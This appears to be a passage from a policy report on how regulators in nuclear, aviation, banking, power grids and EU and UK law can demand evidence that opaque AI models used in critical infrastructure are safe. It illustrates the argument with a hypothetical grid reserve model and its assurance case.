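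### How an assurance case works

An assurance case starts with a claim about the system that could turn out to be false. It supports the claim with evidence, such as a test result, and an argument for why that evidence is enough. A good case also lists reasons the claim might be false despite the evidence, and how the operator has dealt with each one.

Suppose the operator's main claim is that, at temperatures down to −20°C, a bad recommendation will leave the grid dangerously short of reserve at most about once in 20 years. Nobody can test that directly, so the operator breaks it into smaller claims.

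| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model makes at most one dangerous error in 10,000 recommendations | 30,000 realistic test cases without one | Cases from the same storm are not independent | The operator, if the vendor permits the tests |
| The vendor trained the model towards the right goal | The penalties for shortfall and surplus in the training code | Past records may misstate how much reserve was needed | Only the vendor |
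| The training data represents the conditions of use | The range and sources of the data | Dangerous combinations may be missing | Only the vendor |
| The model in use is the one that assessors tested | A file hash or cryptographic proof | The surrounding software may have changed | Only the vendor, while it hosts the model |
| The monitor catches 99.5% of dangerous errors | About 600 caught in a row | A faulty sensor may mislead both model and monitor | The operator, apart from details of the model's data sources |
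| The model and monitor still work at −20°C | Simulated freezes | The simulator may have the same gaps as the records | Nobody has real cases |
| The written rule can take over in time | Code reviews and practice drills | Neighbours may switch to their own rules at the same moment | The operator, but only the vendor knows who else uses the model |

The argument connects these claims to the main one. If one in 10,000 recommendations is dangerously wrong, the model makes about 10.5 dangerous errors a year. If the monitor catches 99.5% of them, one gets through about every 19 years, which is close to the target.

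However, the doubts add up. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the seven claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 35% (7 × 5%). To guarantee 95% confidence that all seven are true, the assessor would need about 99.3% confidence in each.

A regulator with the right powers could order the vendor to reveal the model's training goal, its data and which version is running. But it could not obtain real cases at −20°C, because nobody has any. The operator could instead narrow its main claim to temperatures above −12°C and use the written rule on colder days. It would lose the model's benefit on those days but have less to prove.

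### What each regulator can demand

Few regulators would see all the evidence in that case. The table compares what companies must show under different regimes and whether the regulator can obtain a vendor's evidence.

| Where | What the company has to show | Who checks | Can the regulator get the vendor's evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear sites | A safety case for the site and its important systems | The site operator, then the nuclear regulator | In effect, because it can refuse permission |
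| European aviation | That a design meets certification rules | The aviation regulator | In effect, because it can refuse a certificate |
| US banks | That the bank manages the risks of its models | The bank, then government examiners | Sometimes, if the vendor performs services for the bank |
| North American grids | That the grid meets reliability standards | The reliability body | Only what the operator holds |
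| EU infrastructure, from December 2027 | That a high-risk AI system meets a list of legal requirements | The vendor, then national authorities | Yes, including source code as a last resort |
| Critical suppliers to UK finance | That key services can withstand disruption | Three financial regulators | Yes, but only from suppliers the Treasury has designated |

### Nuclear sites

British nuclear operators must justify computer-based safety systems in two ways, according to Adelard's report for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). They must show production excellence, meaning good practice at every stage from the first specification to the installed system. They must also provide independent confidence-building measures, meaning a thorough assessment of whether the finished system is fit for purpose. Adelard expects both requirements to apply to systems that contain AI.

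Production excellence gives confidence in ordinary software because each stage of development can catch mistakes from earlier stages. A trained network's weights can't be traced back to requirements, so Adelard doubts that following a standard would remove faults in the same way. It is also unclear which standard to follow. Several international ones have appeared in the past few years, but AI development is still experimental and varies between projects, so any definition of good practice could soon be out of date.

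Independent assessment should make up for some of this, but the assessors face much the same obstacle. They can often do little with a trained model except test it as a black box, and they can't test enough inputs to be sure how it will behave on the rest. AI therefore weakens both parts of the justification because nobody can trace how the design produces the behaviour.

Adelard recommends assessing the whole system, including its operators and safeguards, before analysing the model. It also expects developers to keep exact records of their data, code and settings so that they can reproduce the model. If a model keeps learning after installation, the operator would have to show that every possible future version was safe, which Adelard thinks is probably infeasible in most cases. The hypothetical vendor's frequent updates would raise a similar problem unless the operator could test each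 version before using it.

Having a person supervise the AI doesn't remove the need for this evidence. Adelard warns that organisations often add a human supervisor as a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for AI errors they could not easily have noticed or explained.

British nuclear operators have experience with secretive vendors, because modern sensors contain software that the maker may treat as confidential. Operators send the maker a detailed questionnaire about how it developed the device, and sometimes they also analyse the source code under a confidentiality agreement. ONR's inspectors have legal powers to demand documents, but the regulator's main strength is that it can withhold permission. If a maker refuses to cooperate, the operator has a gap in its safety case and may have to buy a different device.

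This puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to use the system. It also gives some vendors a reason to leave the market, since a maker that sells most of its sensors to food factories may not think a few nuclear sales are worth the trouble.

### Aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an approach called learning assurance, which tries to use checks on data and training to make up for the fact that a model's weights can't be traced to requirements. EASA's 2024 guidance covers AI that assists people or shares tasks with them. In November 2025, EASA published a first proposal to turn this work into formal regulatory material.

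A developer first defines the operational design domain, the conditions in which the model has to work. It then shows that its data represents those conditions, and keeps the test data separate from the training data. After training, it checks the model's performance and stability on the test data. It repeats these checks after converting the model to run on the aircraft's hardware, because the conversion can change the model's outputs. The developer also needs evidence that the model generalises, meaning that it performs about as well on new inputs from the domain as on the training data.

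If the reserve model's domain extended to −20°C, a reviewer following this process would quickly notice that the training data stopped at −12°C. Missing combinations of inputs take more work to find. If the reviewer divides each of the 20 inputs into ten ranges, each of the 190 pairs of inputs has 100 combinations of ranges, so a program would have to search the training data for 19,000 combinations.

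That check could pass even if the data contained no calm, very cold day with several power stations under repair, because each pair of those three conditions might appear on other days. Checking every group of three inputs would reveal the gap, but there are 1.14 million combinations. Many would be missing from the data because they never happen, such as extreme heat on a midwinter night, so someone who knows the grid would have to decide which gaps matter.

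Learning assurance requires a developer to collect the evidence about goals and data that the grid operator lacks, but it can't supply examples of conditions that nobody has recorded. EASA can insist on seeing the evidence because aircraft equipment needs its approval. A vendor of reserve software can sell to a grid operator without an equivalent certificate.

### Banks

US bank regulators rely mainly on banks to check their own models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which replaced guidance from 2011. The new guidance mostly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

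In the guidance, a careful bank examines a model's design, assumptions and data before using it. The bank then compares the model's outputs with actual outcomes and keeps monitoring it as conditions change. Reviewers should have the expertise to find problems, the independence to report them and the influence to get them fixed. If a bank urgently needs a model it hasn't finished validating, it can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely.

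Banks should also assess the combined risk from models that share data, assumptions or methods. A bank can do this for the models it uses, but it may not know that its competitors have bought the same ones. Only a regulator or the vendor could see the risk across the whole sector.

The agencies accept that a bank may never receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but they still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance. A bank can measure performance by comparing predictions with results, but it can't learn much about the development data unless the vendor describes it. The 2011 guidance was more specific, and told banks to require evidence from vendors about a product's design and intended use and to plan for losing access to the model.

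Neither version gave banks a right to the vendor's files, and the new one is explicitly not binding. The agencies write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or behave in an unsafe or unsound way. A separate law lets them examine companies that perform certain services for banks, possibly including some vendors that host models.

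The guidance also excludes generative AI, such as language models, and AI agents, because the agencies regard them as novel and rapidly evolving. It covers a neural network that predicts loan defaults, but not an agent that gathers documents and decides on the loan. The agencies expect a bank's general risk management to cover whatever the guidance leaves out. According to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance*, the agencies planned to follow the guidance with a request for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones. The OCC, one of the three agencies, meanwhile withdrew the model risk section of its examiners' handbook.

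The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* predicts that examiners will still ask how banks test and challenge their AI agents, because banks must still operate safely. It notes that the US Government Accountability Office found the 2011 guidance to be a rule under federal law, even though it was labelled guidance. Banks might therefore have to meet unwritten expectations.

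The same piece warns that banks may bear most of the cost when an agent fails. It reports that vendor contracts limit liability to 12 months of fees, and that new standard policy terms have let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover since January. An insurer that can't estimate the risk of an opaque model can refuse to cover it rather than obtain the vendor's evidence. The bank is then exposed to a loss it may not be able to predict either.

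### Power grids

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding standards for the power grids of the US and much of Canada. US operators that break one can face fines of more than $1 million a day. The standards often specify a result and leave the method to the operator. One, for example, requires those responsible for balancing the grid to prepare enough reserve to cover the most serious single loss, such as the failure of the largest power station. A person, a written rule or a neural network could choose the amount.

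NERC has discussed AI in control rooms in a non-binding white paper. NERC's reliability standards were written for the grid as a whole and don't set an accuracy test for machine-learning models.

Judging results means that the operator can't excuse a shortage by blaming the vendor's secrecy, and that NERC doesn't have to write a new rule for every new type of model. But this method may reveal a bad model only after it has failed. For example, an operator could meet the standard for ten mild years with a model that would recommend far too little reserve in the first severe freeze.

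NERC's authority covers companies that own, operate or use the main grid, but not those that only sell them software. Its supply chain standard requires operators to have a plan for cyber security risks when they buy important control systems. The plan must include a process for vendors to disclose known vulnerabilities. The standard does not cover the contract terms or whether the vendor keeps to them, so an operator could comply by asking for information even if the vendor refused to give it. Because the standard concerns security flaws, a vendor could also answer every question about them without revealing how often its model was wrong in storms.

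CISA's joint guidance from December 2025 covers more of what an operator should ask an AI vendor, but it is voluntary. A vendor therefore has no legal duty to explain how its model calculates the reserve that a US grid operator is legally required to keep.

### Rules that apply across sectors

The EU's AI Act gives authorities much stronger rights. It classes AI as high-risk if a company intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The vendor of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use relevant and sufficiently representative data, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The vendor must also tell customers, in the instructions, how accurate the system is and which known circumstances could make it dangerous. These duties were to apply from August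 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

The vendor of an infrastructure system normally checks its own compliance, without an outside assessor. National authorities can then demand full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data. They can demand source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and have already found that tests and documents are not enough. They must protect any trade secrets they receive.

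Authorities might not learn what they need to know about a neural network from its source code, because the network's behaviour depends mainly on its weights. The Act's rules for outside assessors mention access to a trained model and its parameters, but those rules don't normally apply to infrastructure. The section on source code doesn't mention parameters, so a vendor might dispute a demand for weights. The right to see training data may be more useful, since an authority would see from the data that the records stopped at −12°C.

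It is also uncertain whether the Act would cover the reserve model. Its preamble describes infrastructure safety components as systems that protect equipment or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as water pressure monitors. A vendor could argue that the model isn't a safety component because setting reserve is part of ordinary grid operation. An authority could reply that the Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people, and that a reserve shortage could endanger people if it led to a blackout.

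Even a system the Act clearly covers might be exempt from these duties if it was already on the market, unless its design later changes significantly. Replacing the neural network with a different type of model would probably count as a significant change. Monthly retraining might not, although it could change the recommendations just as much.

Once the Act's duties apply, a vendor will have to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning about it. The report could help an authority warn other operators, but only after the first operator has been harmed.

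The US has no comparable federal law, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing voluntary guidance. In April, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced that NIST would develop a profile adapting its general framework for managing AI risks to critical infrastructure. The profile is meant to help operators turn their needs into requirements that developers and vendors can act on.

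The plans include rigorous testing, fail-safe operation, and graceful degradation, in which a system loses performance gradually instead of failing all at once. Examples include plant monitors that watch for conditions in which engineers have not verified them, and diagnostic tools that come with a list of their AI components. Sheh and Stanley also want the profile to make the AI supply chain easier to see.

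The concept note doesn't specify an error rate or how many test cases would be enough. If the finished profile doesn't either, a vendor could follow it and still have little evidence about severe freezes. But the profile could help a small water utility, which might have nobody who knows what to ask, and utilities that bargain as a group could copy its wording into their contracts.

### Suppliers that many firms share

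Britain has created powers over suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Treasury designates companies as critical third parties, and three regulators then oversee them. According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, the regulators can gather information, assess resilience, and make and enforce rules for these suppliers. Few other regimes covered here give regulators direct authority over companies because of what they supply to others.

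Parliament's Treasury Committee wanted the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026. The first four designations took effect on 13 July and covered Oracle and the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that five more followed in November. These five firms supply services such as investment software, financial data and payments.

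OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the nine. Breeden wrote in April that the Treasury could designate an AI provider if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability. Several of the cloud companies also sell AI, but the oversight covers only the services that the financial system depends on.

At UK financial firms, 53% of high-materiality systems (those that matter most to a firm) use third-party AI, Wraight (2026) reports, citing the latest survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The figure doesn't show how many of these systems use the same model, which a regulator would need to know to estimate the risk of them failing together.

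Designation also addresses a different problem from the one the grid operator faces. It is meant to manage the risk that a service fails or is disrupted, but a model that is always available could still give the same bad advice to 50 banks. In a letter in Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026), the City minister, Rachel Blake, explained that designation implies no judgement about the quality, security or reliability of a supplier's services. The banks remain responsible for checking those themselves.

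Sheldon Mills of the FCA argued in July that Britain should review whether general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini themselves need regulation, because they now influence people's financial decisions (Stanciuc, 2026, *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*).

For the grid, a similar regime could require the reserve vendor to tell a regulator which operators use its model, when it updates the model and what data it relies on. The regulator could then identify 20 neighbouring operators with the same weakness without giving any of them the vendor's customer list.

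### Do the rules only create paperwork?

An assurance case can look thorough and still be wrong. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was supposed to have identified such dangers. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the contractor had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Many of the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as a way to document this.

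Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage this mistake because people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and may overlook contrary evidence. She also noted that little research had tested whether safety cases reduce accidents. Language models could make the problem worse because they can write hundreds of pages of plausible argument in minutes.

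Companies can also comply only on paper without a formal safety case. The American Banker piece notes that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal auditors, yet both collapsed in accounting scandals. It argues that many banks now have AI committees and lists of approved tools but could not prove that staff follow the rules.

These examples are a good reason to distrust long documents, but not to stop asking for evidence. A regulator can ask for results that might embarrass the company. The reserve vendor could write 200 pages about its approach to quality without risking anything, but a bad model would be much harder to hide if the vendor had to publish its error rate in the last five storms. Independent reviewers could also write the list of doubts, so that somebody has a reason to look for danger.

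Another complaint is that rules delay AI that would make infrastructure safer or cheaper. The American Banker piece agrees that applying the 2011 guidance rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful adoption. A second American Banker commentary, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, says the new guidance recognises the risk of not using models. That risk exists outside banking too. PG&E says its fault-detection models helped it prevent potential fires, and it might have failed to prevent some of them if it had needed years to justify the models.

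There is less evidence that rules in general are the main obstacle. Breeden reports that many respondents to a British consultation on AI in finance saw no regulatory barriers to using it safely and responsibly. They may have been reluctant to criticise their own regulators, but the industry has also welcomed Britain's flexible approach, which applies the same broad principles to every type of model. Flexible principles cause less delay because they let firms choose their own methods, but they also make it easier for a firm to accept weak evidence.

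As with reliability targets, the sensible compromise is to ask for more evidence where a wrong output could do more harm. The first American Banker piece also takes a middle position. It supports removing a framework that doesn't suit AI agents, but argues that putting nothing in its place would be dangerous.

Pendleton and colleagues argue that waiting is also risky. They compare AI to the internet connections that utilities began adding to their systems in the 1990s, which have exposed them to cyber threats ever since. Their agenda applies to AI the established practices for adopting risky technology. They call on federal and state governments, businesses and other organisations to act now, before AI becomes so embedded in infrastructure that fixing problems is too expensive. They also warn that as AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in or reverse course.

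That is a strong argument for settling access rights early, because an operator can demand test results much more easily before it signs a contract than after it has retired the people who used to set the reserve. It is a weaker argument for detailed technical rules, because Adelard may be right that today's good practice will soon be out of date. A rule on how vendors train models could be obsolete within a few years, but a duty to disclose the range of the training data, the error rate in storms and the date of each update would remain useful even if the reserve model were no longer a neural network.
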